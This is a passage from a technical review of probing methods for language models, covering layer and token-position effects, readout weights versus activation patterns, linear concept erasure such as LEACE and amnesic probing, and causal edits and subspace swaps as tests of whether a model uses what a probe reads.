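The study used 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia to compare links within a phrase with links between the main verb and its direct dependents. In "The concert caused a major stir", the link between "major" and "stir" is within a phrase, and the link between "caused" and "stir" is between the main verb and a dependent. In both sizes of BERT, links within phrases had lower expected layers than links to the main verb. This suggests that BERT builds phrases first and then combines them. In GPT-2, the two types had similar expected layers.

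Some of the difference in BERT may come from the distance between words. "Major" and "stir" are adjacent, but "caused" and "stir" are three words apart, and structural probes are less accurate on long links. Comparing links of equal length would show how much of the ordering remains without this effect.

*Derivational Probing* also tested whether BERT's grammatical errors are related to the layers in which it links words together. It used 1,000 pairs such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" and the same sentence with "avoids". For sentences the model got wrong, the links to the main verb tended to form in earlier layers in BERT-base but in later layers in BERT-large. The paper proposes that there is an optimal layer range for combining phrases. However, the two models made only 16 and 17 errors, and the opposite results could also mean that the layer has no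 consistent effect.

An expected layer is a better estimate than a peak of where the model computes something, because it depends on when the information becomes readable. But it can't show whether the model computed a property or only put an existing one into a form the probe can read, and it doesn't show which later layers use the result.

### Token positions

A question can change what a model's activations contain, so a probe's success at the end of a prompt is ambiguous. In the prompt *The last letter of the word "cat" is*, a probe on the final token might be reading spelling information that the model always stores with "cat", or information that the model computed because of the question.

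To separate these, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (*Character Information in Language Models*, 2026) also probed the word's own tokens in the sentence *The word "cat" appears in this sentence.* In a decoder, the activations at those tokens can depend only on the word itself and the text before it, which contains no question. The researchers tested 16 open models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on eleven spelling tasks. They used linear classification probes, tested them on held-out words, and chose the layer using data outside each test set.

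A probe could do fairly well by knowing only a word's length and which letters it contains. The researchers therefore measured how far each probe exceeded the best predictor based on such facts. These are averages over the 16 models for prompts without worked examples, with accuracy in percent and the other columns in percentage points above it:

| Property | Accuracy from word facts alone | At the word | At the end, no question | At the end, with question |
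|---|---|---|---|---|
| First letter | 45.7 | +50.8 | +43.6 | +53.7 |
| Last letter | 54.7 | +31.4 | +11.5 | +35.6 |
| Most frequent letter | 44.2 | +16.5 | +8.4 | +28.3 |
| Word length | 36.3 | +0.3 | +2.9 | +19.3 |

In all 16 models, the first three properties were linearly readable at the word. Much of the signal was already in the input embedding, before any layer had processed it: 73% for the last letter, 82% for the most frequent letter and a little over half for the first letter.

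The signal that depends on the question behaved differently. For the last letter, each tenfold increase in model size added 12.6 points to the difference between prompts with and without the question. That growth came from the second half of the network. Accuracy also rose by a smaller amount at about 10% of the depth, and this rise was similar in models of every size. Reporting only a single peak layer would mix these two effects.

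In the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, the last letter was less readable at the end of the question (25.7 points) than at the word (30.7). In Phi-4 (14 billion parameters), it was more readable at the end of the question (43.4) than at the word (34.4). Acharya and colleagues conclude that the late signal isn't simply a copy of what a linear probe reads at the word. The model might combine information from several tokens, compute something new, or re-encode the letter in a form that suits a linear probe. Their measurements can't distinguish these explanations.

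They also asked about one property while probing for another. When they probed for the last letter, about 70% of the question's effect appeared only when the question was about the last letter. Asking about a different property of the word contributed only 8%.

Differences of up to about 5 points between prompts may reflect the preceding words rather than the question. When the question came before the word, the last letter seemed more readable at the word in all 16 models. But changing the opening from *The word* to *In the word*, which adds no question, had a similar effect.

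The study held out whole words but not individual tokens, so the probe may have seen a test word's last token in training and learned which letter that token ends in. The researchers didn't run a control with random labels or try non-linear probes at the word. They also made no interventions, so they don't claim that the models use either signal.

### When a probe finds nothing

When predicting word length from activations at the word, the linear probe did no better than a predictor given only which letters the word contained. So this probe could not extract more about length than those letters provide. That doesn't show the information is absent there, because a word's tokens determine its length, and in principle some function could recover it from the last token's activation.

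Even the best possible probe can fail on each activation separately when the information depends on several activations together. In the earlier example, the label was the product of two independent signs, h₁ and h₂. If one token's activation contained only h₁ and another's only h₂, no function of either activation alone could predict the label better than chance.

Information can also be spread across layers. Shai and colleagues needed the activations of all layers together to recover the belief states of one of their processes. If a probe fails at one site, and it had enough training data, a researcher can conclude only that this type of probe can't recover the information from that site alone.

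### Readout weights and activation patterns

Even when a probe succeeds at the right layer and token, its weights can mislead us about which directions carry the information. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explained this problem for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Researchers had been treating a large weight on an electrode as a sign that the electrode picked up the activity of interest.

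Their simplest example has two channels. The first contains a signal s plus a disturbance d, such as a heartbeat, and the second contains only the disturbance:

x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d.

The best readout is x₁ − x₂ = s, with weights w = (1, −1). It weights x₂ as heavily as x₁, even though x₂ contains no signal, because subtracting x₂ cancels the disturbance in x₁.

To find out how the signal appears in the data, Haufe and colleagues convert the weights into an activation pattern. For a single readout, the pattern is

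a = Σw / (wᵀΣw),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the data, which records how much each pair of channels varies together. Each entry of a is therefore the covariance between one channel and the readout, divided by the readout's variance. If s has variance 1, d has variance 4 and the two are uncorrelated, then

Σ = (5 4; 4 4), Σw = (5 − 4, 4 − 4) = (1, 0) and wᵀΣw = 1.

The pattern is (1, 0), which correctly shows that the signal is in the first channel only. The weights and the pattern point in the same direction if the channels are uncorrelated and have equal variance, but the coordinates of real activations rarely meet that condition.

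In a second example, the channel without any signal gets the larger weight. Two classes have averages of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so they differ only in the first channel, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2) because it uses the second channel to reduce the noise in the first. This raises the correlation with the correct labels from 0.83 to 0.92.

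#### Logistic regression or class means?

There are two common ways to get a direction from labeled activations. Logistic regression fits weights that give the correct labels high probability. The other method subtracts the average activation of one class from that of the other. Here, a feature's own direction means the direction in which the activation moves when only that feature changes. Which method recovers this direction depends on what else varies across the labeled activations.

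If everything else has the same average in both classes, the difference of class means recovers the feature's direction, even if the noise is correlated. In the heartbeat example with s = ±1, the class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so their difference is (2, 0).

Logistic regression is trained to separate the classes, so its weights also depend on the noise. Let θ be the difference of class means. If the noise is normally distributed with the same covariance matrix N in both classes, then with enough data the weights become proportional to N⁻¹θ. They point along θ when the noise is equally strong in every direction, but in general they point in a different direction. In the second example, θ is (3, 0) and N⁻¹θ is proportional to (1, 2).

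The difference of class means can fail to isolate a feature that logistic regression recovers perfectly. Suppose the heartbeat averages 1 unit higher when s = +1 than when s = −1. The difference of class means is then (3, 1), which mixes the signal with the heartbeat, even though the readout x₁ − x₂ still equals s. Converting the readout's weights into a pattern doesn't remove the heartbeat, because the pattern is also proportional to (3, 1). Similarly, if texts with the same meaning tend to share a topic, a pattern for meaning will partly reflect topic.

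### The directions that B reads

The rows of a similarity probe's matrix B are readout weights, so they can also include directions that only cancel interference. In the heartbeat example, B = (1 −1) gives the squared distance (s − s′)², which measures differences in s exactly. Treating the row of B as the location of s would again be partly wrong, because one of its two entries only cancels interference.

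For the whole matrix, the corresponding patterns are the columns of

A = ΣBᵀ(BΣBᵀ)⁻¹,

provided that the probe's outputs are not linearly dependent. Since BA = I, adding Ap to an activation moves the probe's output by exactly p. The pseudo-inverse that Diego-Simón and colleagues used to map a direction back into the model has the same effect on the probe, but it gives the shortest vector that does so. For B = (1 −1), the shortest vector is (0.5, −0.5) and the pattern is (1, 0). A later layer that reads only the first coordinate would receive twice as large a change from the pattern.

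The pattern also depends less on the coordinates the model uses for its activations. If someone rewrites the model in different coordinates and retrains the probe, the pattern changes the same way the activations do. The shortest vector generally doesn't, because changing coordinates can change which vector is shortest.

#### One sufficient place among several

Neither B nor its pattern shows that other directions lack the information. Suppose an activation contains the same number m in two coordinates, (m, m). The maps (1 0), (0 1) and (½ ½) all recover m. Training may find any of them, and a penalty on large weights favours the last. Finding (1 0) would correctly indicate that m is in the first coordinate, but m could still be read from the second if the first were deleted.

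A probe's low rank also doesn't show that the information is confined to the subspace the probe uses. The semantic polar probe needed only about 32 dimensions for most of its performance, but the other 4,064 dimensions might contain a second copy of the information. To check, one could erase the 32-dimensional subspace and train a new probe on what remains.

Diera and Scherp studied redundancy with sparse autoencoders, networks that represent an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. For each relation, they selected the features with the largest weights in a linear probe (256 of 32,768 on Llama-3.1-8B). They added those features to pairs of unrelated words, or removed them from pairs that had the relation, and recorded how the probe's output changed.

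| Relation | Net share switched to the relation when added | Share of correct answers lost when removed | Change in the probe's margin when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | 0.66 | 0.24 | −0.35 |
| Antonym | 0.79 | 0.62 | −0.49 |
| Hypernym | 0.69 | 0.35 | −0.18 |
| Hyponym | 0.75 | 0.41 | −0.94 |

The shares are fractions of all test pairs, and the margin is a standardised measure of how much higher the probe scores the right relation than the next best one. Adding features worked well for hypernyms and hyponyms, but removing them reduced the margin much more for hyponyms. Diera and Scherp conclude that Llama encodes hypernymy redundantly and hyponymy in a compact set of features.

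The margins support this better than the lost answers do, since 0.35 and 0.41 are not far apart. A large weight also doesn't show that a feature carries the information, because the feature may instead cancel interference, as the second channel does in the heartbeat example. The researchers kept the same probe after removing the features, so they did not test whether a new probe could find the relation in the rest of the activation. Because they measured the effects only on the probe, the results don't show how the model's own output would change.

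### Does a successful edit confirm the location?

If editing a model at one place changes a fact it reports, that might confirm that the model stores the fact there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly.

The researchers located each fact by causal tracing. They added noise to the subject of a prompt, so that the model no longer gave the right answer, and then restored activations at one place from a run without noise. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The more of that probability a restored activation brings back, the more information about the fact it presumably contains. The researchers restored five adjacent layers at a time.

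They then used ROME, a method that edits the weights of one layer, to make the model give a false answer. If location mattered, edits should have worked best at the layers where tracing had found the fact. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the tracing effect and the edit's success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

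Those percentages need careful interpretation because ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. The layer's influence may largely reflect failures at the last layer, and there was little variation elsewhere for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues report the same conclusion with other editing methods, measures of success, models and datasets. They also designed a task that closely matched tracing, in which the edit had to restore the correct answer despite the noise. Tracing predicted success on that task, but the choice of layer predicted it far better.

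Causal tracing might still correctly locate a fact in the activations. The experiment shows that an edit can override the fact at other layers too, so a successful edit is not good evidence of where the fact was.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) later found the same problem when probes chose the location. They repeated an earlier experiment on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention in each layer. They trained a logistic-regression probe on each head to distinguish truthful from untruthful answers and selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. Adding the difference of class means at those heads made the model's answers more truthful, and the same procedure at 16 random heads did much worse.

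This result may not show that the selected heads are special. The edit came from the same activations as the probes, so it may have been a poor edit wherever the probes were inaccurate. Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best edit at each set of heads by training a small change to the model that raised the probability of truthful answers relative to untruthful ones. The best edit at the 16 selected heads worked about as well as training without restricting the heads, but the best edit at a random set of 16 heads was often just as effective.

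The researchers tried editing 24 random heads one at a time, and in 5 of them an edit was as effective as the unrestricted one. None of the 5 had high probe accuracy. A trained edit can apparently introduce a signal that later layers respond to, whether or not the head previously contained anything about truth. The study covers one property in one model, but a single counterexample is enough to show that a successful edit doesn't reliably show where the information is.

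The heads with accurate probes did have a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which are scored by comparing the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers. These heads may therefore have some special influence on those probabilities but not on the answers the model writes. Wang and Veitch caution that this advantage is not rigorous evidence of localisation either.

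## Does the model use what the probe reads?

A probe can recover information that the rest of the model doesn't use. This happens in the three-text example when the next layer uses only the first coordinate. Real networks also contain information that their task doesn't require.

### Information the task doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one version of the task, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help the network choose an answer. They then probed the network on separate sentences in both tenses. In one design, the probe identified the tense with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% when the network had been trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. Probes for whether a verb's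 subject or object was singular or plural gave similar results.

Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors at the network's input. When the researchers started from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4% for networks trained on the full dataset. But the probe still scored 63.1% on a network that also started from random vectors and was trained only on the past tense, compared with 50% for guessing. Representing tense neither helps nor hurts a network's performance when all its training examples share one tense.

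Ravichander and colleagues got the same result on an artificial task, in which a network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings, which did not affect the answer. A probe detected the "c" well above chance. The probe did worse on networks with smaller vectors, although those networks did the task equally well, so spare capacity may be one reason that networks retain irrelevant information.

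These were small networks of an older type, but more recent models behave similarly. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to three vision-language models and asked questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" Linear probes on the activations could read the sphere's size and material almost perfectly, as well as the colours and shapes of the other objects, although the question mentioned none of these.

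Some of this information also reached the logits, the models' scores for each possible next word. The logits for "yes" and "no" mainly contained information that affects the answer, such as how blurred the image was. Probes given more of the top logits could also read the sphere's size and material. Information can therefore change the probabilities of other words without changing the one-word answer, so anyone claiming that a model uses some information should specify which output it affects.

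### Right in the activations, wrong in the answer

A probe can also read the right answer from a model's activations when the model gives a wrong one. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-3B on prompts that set KEY1 to "apple" and later KEY2 to "banana", with 256 tokens of filler after each, and then asked for KEY1. The model ranked the correct word highest among about 50 candidates in 25.5% of trials. In the trials where it chose a wrong candidate, a linear probe on the final layer identified the correct one 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance.

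Accuracy fell to 0.390 with twice as much filler. In a harder task, the prompt changed the value of one key several times and the model had to give the first value. On this task the probe scored 0.354 with the shorter filler and 0.124 with the longer. All four scores are well above chance, but the probe usually found the right word only in the easiest setting.

Karim and colleagues describe the correct value as present but not used. They define the available information as I(V; H), where V is the correct value and H is the final activation, and the used information as I(V; Y), where Y is the model's choice among the candidates. The two quantities do differ, but "not used" is too strong. The model chose correctly about twelve times as often as chance, so the value had some influence on its answers. I(V; Y) also ignores everything in the model's output except that choice.

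#### A wrong top choice or lost information?

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, make this second point precise. Let Z be the correct answer, R the final activation, S the logits of the candidate answers, and Ẑ the candidate with the highest logit. The model computes S from R, and Ẑ from S, so the data-processing inequality gives

H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ),

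where H is the uncertainty that remains about Z. If a probe on R does better than the model's answer Ẑ, the loss could have occurred at either step. The model's output layer has discarded information only if H(Z | S) is greater than H(Z | R).

In the counterexample, the answer Z is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The activation is R = Z, and the logits are S = (0, Z − 2).

| Correct answer | Activation | Logits for 0 and 1 | Model's answer |
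|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, −2) | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | (0, −1) | 0 |

The model always answers 0, and a probe on the activation is right every time the model is wrong. But the logits also determine the correct answer, because the second logit is −2 for one correct answer and −1 for the other. The remaining uncertainty about the correct answer is 0 bits given the activation, 0 bits given the logits, and 1 bit given the model's answer, so all the information is lost when the model picks the highest logit. Adding 1.5 to the second logit would make every answer correct.

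Testing a probe only on the model's errors can also make it look better than it is. In this example, the model is wrong only when the answer is 1, so a "probe" that ignored the activation and always output 1 would also be right on every error. With 50 candidates the effect is likely to be much smaller, but it would still be worth reporting a baseline that guesses from the pattern of the model's errors.

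Ravulapalli and Chadha looked for lost information in a real model by training one linear decoder on the final activation of Pythia-1.4B and another on its logits for 25 candidates. On the 193 test trials that the fully trained model got wrong, the decoders' losses differed by only 0.007, in favour of the logits (95% interval −0.179 to 0.162). The activation decoder was right on 14.0% of those trials and the logit decoder on 18.1%. The experiment found no sign that the output layer discards the answer, but with 20 training examples per candidate and a new prompt format in the test, it could have missed a moderate loss of information. The same comparison on the Qwen errors would show whether the probe's score of 0.739 reflects anything missing from the logits.

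### Does behaviour match the geometry?

Researchers can investigate whether a model uses a similarity by comparing the similarities in its activations with those in its behaviour. This comparison provides the weakest kind of evidence because it changes nothing inside the model.

*From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models two word-association tasks with 5,000 nouns. In the forced-choice task, a model saw a noun and picked the two most closely related words from a list of 16. In free association, it produced five related words. The researchers counted two nouns as similar if the model responded to them in similar ways, and compared this similarity with the raw cosine between the nouns' activations after subtracting the average activation.

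The average correlation was between 0.346 and 0.463 for forced choice, depending on the prompt used to collect the activations, and between 0.140 and 0.199 for free association. The correlation may be higher for forced choice simply because its data are less scattered. In free association, two related nouns can bring up few of the same words.

A model's activations matched those of the other seven models much more closely than they matched its own behaviour, with average correlations between 0.573 and about 0.80. All eight models learned from human text, which could produce similar activations and similar word choices without one causing the other. To allow for this, Schiekiera and colleagues predicted each model's similarities for held-out words from the other models and from standard word vectors. Adding the model's own behaviour raised the average R² only from 0.569 to 0.587. They call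 their analysis correlational and suggest editing or removing activations to see whether the model's choices change.

### Erasing the probe's subspace

If a model uses some information, removing it should change the model's output. For a similarity probe with matrix B, the obvious edit is the smallest change that makes the probe's output zero. This means finding the shortest vector δ with B(h − δ) = 0, or Bδ = Bh. The pseudo-inverse gives it directly as δ = B⁺Bh, so the edit is

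h ← (I − B⁺B)h.

Replacing h with (I − B⁺B)h removes the part of h that lies in the directions B reads and leaves the part at right angles to them unchanged. Since BB⁺B = B, the probe's new output is B(I − B⁺B)h = 0, so every distance it computes is also zero.

In the three-text example, B = (0 1) and the edit sets the second coordinate to zero. The edit has an effect only if the next layer reads that coordinate.

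Making the probe's output zero doesn't necessarily remove the information, though. In the heartbeat example, the activation is (s + d, d), where s is the signal and d the disturbance, and B = (1 −1) recovers s exactly. Erasing that direction replaces both coordinates with their average:

(s + d, d) → (d + s/2, d + s/2).

The original probe can no longer detect the signal, but half of the signal remains, mixed with the disturbance. If s has variance 1 and d has variance 4, each coordinate still has a correlation of 0.24 with s. The edit failed because it used the readout weights instead of the direction in which the signal changes the activation.

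#### Exact linear erasure

The method in *LEACE* (2023) avoids this problem. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations and μ their mean. The edit is

h ← h − Σ^(1/2) P (Σ^(1/2))⁺ (h − μ).

Read from right to left, the formula first subtracts the mean and rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance. The matrix P then keeps only the directions that covary with the label, Σ^(1/2) undoes the rescaling, and the result is subtracted from the original activation. In the heartbeat example, this subtracts (s, 0) and leaves (d, d), which contains none of the signal.

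*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) states that the method guarantees that, after the edit, no linear predictor of the label has a lower expected loss than one that ignores the activation. No other affine edit achieves this with a smaller average squared change. Non-linear functions, including the model's later layers, may still recover the label. If the correct label is available when the model runs, *LEACE* gives a smaller edit, which subtracts the part of the activation that a linear regression predicts from the label.

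These labels belong to single activations, whereas a similarity probe's targets belong to pairs. The guarantee still carries over to pairs when the classes are equally common. Because the edit gives every class the same average activation, the average squared distance between two activations from the same class then equals that between two from different classes, for every B. A researcher can also erase a word's depth in a parse tree this way, because depth is a label for a single activation. The method doesn't directly apply to the distance between two words, which belongs to a pair.

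#### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used erasure to test which grammatical properties BERT needs to predict words. They trained a linear classifier for a property, removed the directions it used from the activations, and repeated this on what remained until no classifier beat guessing. They then passed the edited activations to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table gives percentages. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

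| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct after erasure | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of grammatical link | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

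A probe could find where phrases begin and end, but erasing this information did not harm word prediction. Across the six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with the damage from erasure. However, the activations came from the end of the network, so BERT may still use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Elazar and colleagues suggest this as a possible explanation for the result.

The drop from 94% to 7% in the first row is much less convincing than it looks. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, and the erasure removed 738 of them. Removing the same number at random left only 12.3% of the words correct, so most of the damage could come from losing nearly the whole activation.

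Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the tests with two more precise methods, mean projection and LEACE. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between that class's average activation and the average of the rest. Each method removed only 41, 45 and 12 directions for the three properties. Each table cell gives the percentage of words predicted correctly after targeted erasure, followed by the percentage after random removal.

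| Property | Repeated classifiers | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of grammatical link | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |
| Part of speech, fine | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With the original method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so those results are not evidence that the model uses those two properties. With both newer methods, targeted removal always did more damage. The estimated importance of grammatical links fell from a loss of 87 percentage points in the original study to a loss of 7 with LEACE.

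The random control matches the number of directions but not the size of the edit. A random 41-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space contains on average 41/768, or 5.3%, of an activation's squared length. The directions that separate grammatical classes may contain much more than that, so some of the remaining difference could come from a larger change to the activation.

Both studies also added the correct labels back after erasure and retrained the prediction layer. With mean projection and LEACE, accuracy recovered to about 97% for all three properties, slightly above the original 94%. This shows that the labels can make up for whatever the erasure removed. It is weaker evidence that the original layer relied on them, because retraining lets the layer use the labels in a new way.

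#### Erasing the correlates too

In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove that a classifier trained to find one property can also rely on others, even if the property's own features predict it perfectly. The proof concerns max-margin classifiers, which choose the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples.

In a small example of the mechanism, the first coordinate is a feature that the model uses, and the second contains the property to be erased, which the model ignores.

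| Activation | Property | After one removal | After two removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | + | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (−1, −1) | − | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (−1, 3) | + | (−2, 2) | (0, 0) |
| (1, −3) | − | (2, −2) | (0, 0) |

The sign of the second coordinate always gives the property. But a boundary based on that coordinate alone comes within 1 unit of the nearest points, while a boundary based on the sum of the coordinates stays 1.41 units away from all of them. The max-margin classifier therefore uses the sum, and removing its direction also destroys the first coordinate of two examples. A second classifier can still read the property from the other two examples, but removing its direction as well leaves nothing of either coordinate. The model's output then collapses, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model had used the property.

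Kumar and colleagues also found this effect on real text. As they increased the correlation between the property and the main task, repeated removal took away more of the features the task needed, until the task classifier did no better than chance. They name amnesic probing as one of the affected methods.

If the points in the four-point example are equally common, mean projection and LEACE would both handle it correctly. The first coordinate has the same average for both values of the property, so neither method changes it. But if (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are much more common than the other two points, the first coordinate predicts the property, and any method that guarantees complete linear erasure has to change it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes a method called SPLINCE, which limits the side effects of erasure by preserving the activations' covariance with the main task's label.

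A drop in performance after erasure is evidence that the model uses the property or something correlated with it. Unchanged performance is also ambiguous if the researcher erased only one probe's subspace, because the model may use a second copy of the information elsewhere.

### Changing the parse instead of removing it

An erasure test predicts only that the model will do worse, which almost any damage can cause. A more informative test replaces one value with another and predicts a particular new output. *What if This Modified That?* (Tucker, Qian and Levy, 2021) did this with structural probes and ambiguous sentences, such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". The missing word should be "were" if the woman saw both the boy and the dog, and "was" if "the dog" starts a new clause.

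The researchers chose one of the sentence's two parse trees as the target. They kept the probe fixed and used gradient descent on its loss to change the sentence's activations until the probe's output matched that tree. They then ran the remaining layers on the edited activations and compared the probabilities of singular and plural verbs.

Each edit serves as a control for the other, because both start from the same activations and both target trees are valid readings of the same words. If any disturbance of a similar size favoured plural verbs, the edit toward the singular tree should favour them too, whereas if the model uses the parse, the two edits should have opposite effects.

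Tucker and colleagues found evidence that a version of BERT-large trained to fill in missing words uses a representation of syntax similar to the probe's. They did not find such evidence for a version trained to answer questions. Both versions were tested on sentences with the same kind of ambiguity. For example, the question-answering version was given "The girl saw the boy with the telescope" and asked who had the telescope. The probes recovered parse trees from this version accurately, but editing its representation of syntax did not change its answers in the way expected if the model used that representation.

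If the model stores more than one copy of the parse, that could explain the negative result, because the edit changes only the copy that the probe reads. A researcher can test this by training a new probe on directions the edit didn't touch. If the new probe still recovers the original parse, the model may still use syntax through the second copy.

The positive result may also have a weakness. Ordinary gradient descent would change each activation only along directions that a linear probe reads. Tucker and colleagues used Adam, which rescales each coordinate of the gradient separately, so their edits could also move activations along directions the probe does not read. They also tried two- and three-layer neural probes, which in some cases worked better than the linear ones.

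#### Correcting wrong answers

Ravulapalli and Chadha used edits to correct a model's mistakes. When their probe disagreed with the model's answer, they added a vector pointing from the model's answer toward the probe's, half as long as the activation. On the fully trained Pythia-1.4B, this corrected 174 of 271 errors. A random vector of the same length corrected 21. Across all 400 test trials, accuracy rose from 32.3% to 75.3%.

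They also report the result earlier in training, after 8,000 steps. At that point the edit corrected 56 of 298 errors, but it also spoiled answers that had been right, so overall accuracy fell slightly, from 25.5% to 23.8%. Counting only corrected errors would have hidden this drop. When the researchers supplied the correct target themselves, the same kind of edit corrected 239 of the 298 errors. The model therefore already responded to the right vector at that stage, and the probe may have chosen the wrong targets.

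This test matches the size of the control edit and predicts a particular answer, so it gives much stronger evidence than a correlation. But Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that it doesn't show the unedited model uses the same direction. An edit can make a model behave as if it used information that it normally doesn't use.

### Swapping subspaces between inputs

Adding a large vector may produce an activation unlike any the model normally computes. A subspace swap reduces this risk by taking the new value from a second input. If h and h′ are activations from the two inputs, the edit is

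h ← h + B⁺B(h′ − h).

The result matches h′ in the directions that the probe reads and h in all others. With B = (0 1), replacing the second coordinate of P = (10, 1) with that of R = (10, −1) gives (10, −1). If the model uses meaning and nothing else differs, this replacement should change its output for P to its output for R.

#### Waking a dormant pathway

A successful swap can still be misleading, Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023, because the edit may work through a pathway that is dormant in normal runs. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, but the next layer does not use it. The second is 0 for every real input, but the next layer would make "were" more likely if it became positive and "was" more likely if it became negative. The model normally chooses the correct verb through some other pathway.

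Now take the direction (1, 1), which combines the two coordinates. The activations for a plural and a singular subject are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Swapping their components along this direction changes the plural activation to

(1, 0) − (1, 1) = (0, −1).

The next layer now favours "was", as a researcher would predict if the model used this direction to determine the subject's number. But the model never uses the first coordinate, and the second, which does affect the output, never varies without an edit. The swap produced this result by making the second coordinate depend on the first.

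The edit changed the output, which may be all that matters if the aim is to control the model. But the change doesn't support the claim that the model used this information before the edit.

A model can use a direction even if the next layer ignores part of it. Suppose plural and singular subjects gave activations of (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the next layer again read only the second coordinate. That coordinate would vary in normal runs, so the model would be using it. Swapping the coordinates separately distinguishes this case from the one with activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0). With (1, 1) and (−1, −1), swapping only the second coordinate changes the verb. With (1, 0) and (−1, 0), swapping either coordinate alone does nothing, and only a swap along the direction that combines them has an effect.

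The risk also depends on how the researcher chose B. In the dormant case, the maps (1 0) and (1 1) give the same distances on all real inputs because the second coordinate is always 0. Training a similarity probe with a penalty on large weights would produce (1 0), and swapping along that direction has no effect. Training a map to make swaps succeed would tend to produce (1 1). Training B on similarity labels alone and keeping it fixed during the causal test is therefore safer. Wang and Veitch's trained edits could improve truthfulness at heads where probes found little, which also shows how much an edit can achieve when its training depends on the output.

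#### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Researchers can extend swaps beyond linear subspaces by translating an activation into the variables of a proposed algorithm, swapping one variable, and translating the result back. Sutter and colleagues argued in 2025 that if the translation can be any function, it can fit almost any algorithm to a network. The test then provides very little information about how the network works.

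To see how this can happen, suppose an input contains two signs, p and q, each +1 or −1. At some layer the network has already multiplied them, and the activation is

(pq, 0.001p).

The next layer reads only the first coordinate and outputs pq. A researcher wrongly proposes that the network stores p and q separately at this layer and multiplies them later. A non-linear map can recover p from the sign of the second coordinate, and q by multiplying p by the first coordinate. To swap p for p′, the inverse map converts (p′, q) into the activation (p′q, 0.001p′). The network then outputs p′q, as the proposed algorithm predicts.

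Every such swap succeeds, although the proposal is false, because the map itself does the multiplication when it translates the new value back. A linear map can't do this multiplication. It reads p from the second coordinate, and swapping that coordinate alone leaves the output at pq.

A natural response is therefore to restrict the map to linear functions, as similarity probes already do. But if the network uses p in some non-linear form, a linear swap may miss it. A researcher who allows non-linear maps can limit their size, test them on held-out inputs, and repeat the procedure on an untrained network.

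### Controls for a test of use

To test whether BERT uses a structural probe's geometry to choose between "was" and "were", a researcher can train the probe's transformation B on parse trees from other sentences and then hold it fixed. If BERT does use the geometry, swapping the plural parse into the ambiguous sentence about the boy and the dog should raise the probability of "were" relative to "was". The reverse swap should lower it, and a swap between two sentences with the same parse should have little effect. The researcher needs to make these predictions before seeing the results, because with 30,000 possible words some probability will always change.

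Editing random subspaces of the same rank as the probe's shows how much the output changes when an edit affects that many directions. Each random edit also needs to have the same length ‖Δh‖ as the targeted one, which the researcher can ensure by rescaling it. Otherwise the probe's subspace may have a larger effect just because activations vary more within it. The steering test on the semantic polar probe had neither control.

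Even a random edit of the right size can be too weak a control. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine between a random direction and any fixed direction is about 1/64, so a random edit barely affects any particular feature that the next layer uses. A stricter control swaps another property that BERT certainly represents, such as the tense of the first verb, using a subspace of the same rank and an edit of the same length. If this edit changes "was" to "were" as often as editing the parse does, the effect isn't specific to syntax.

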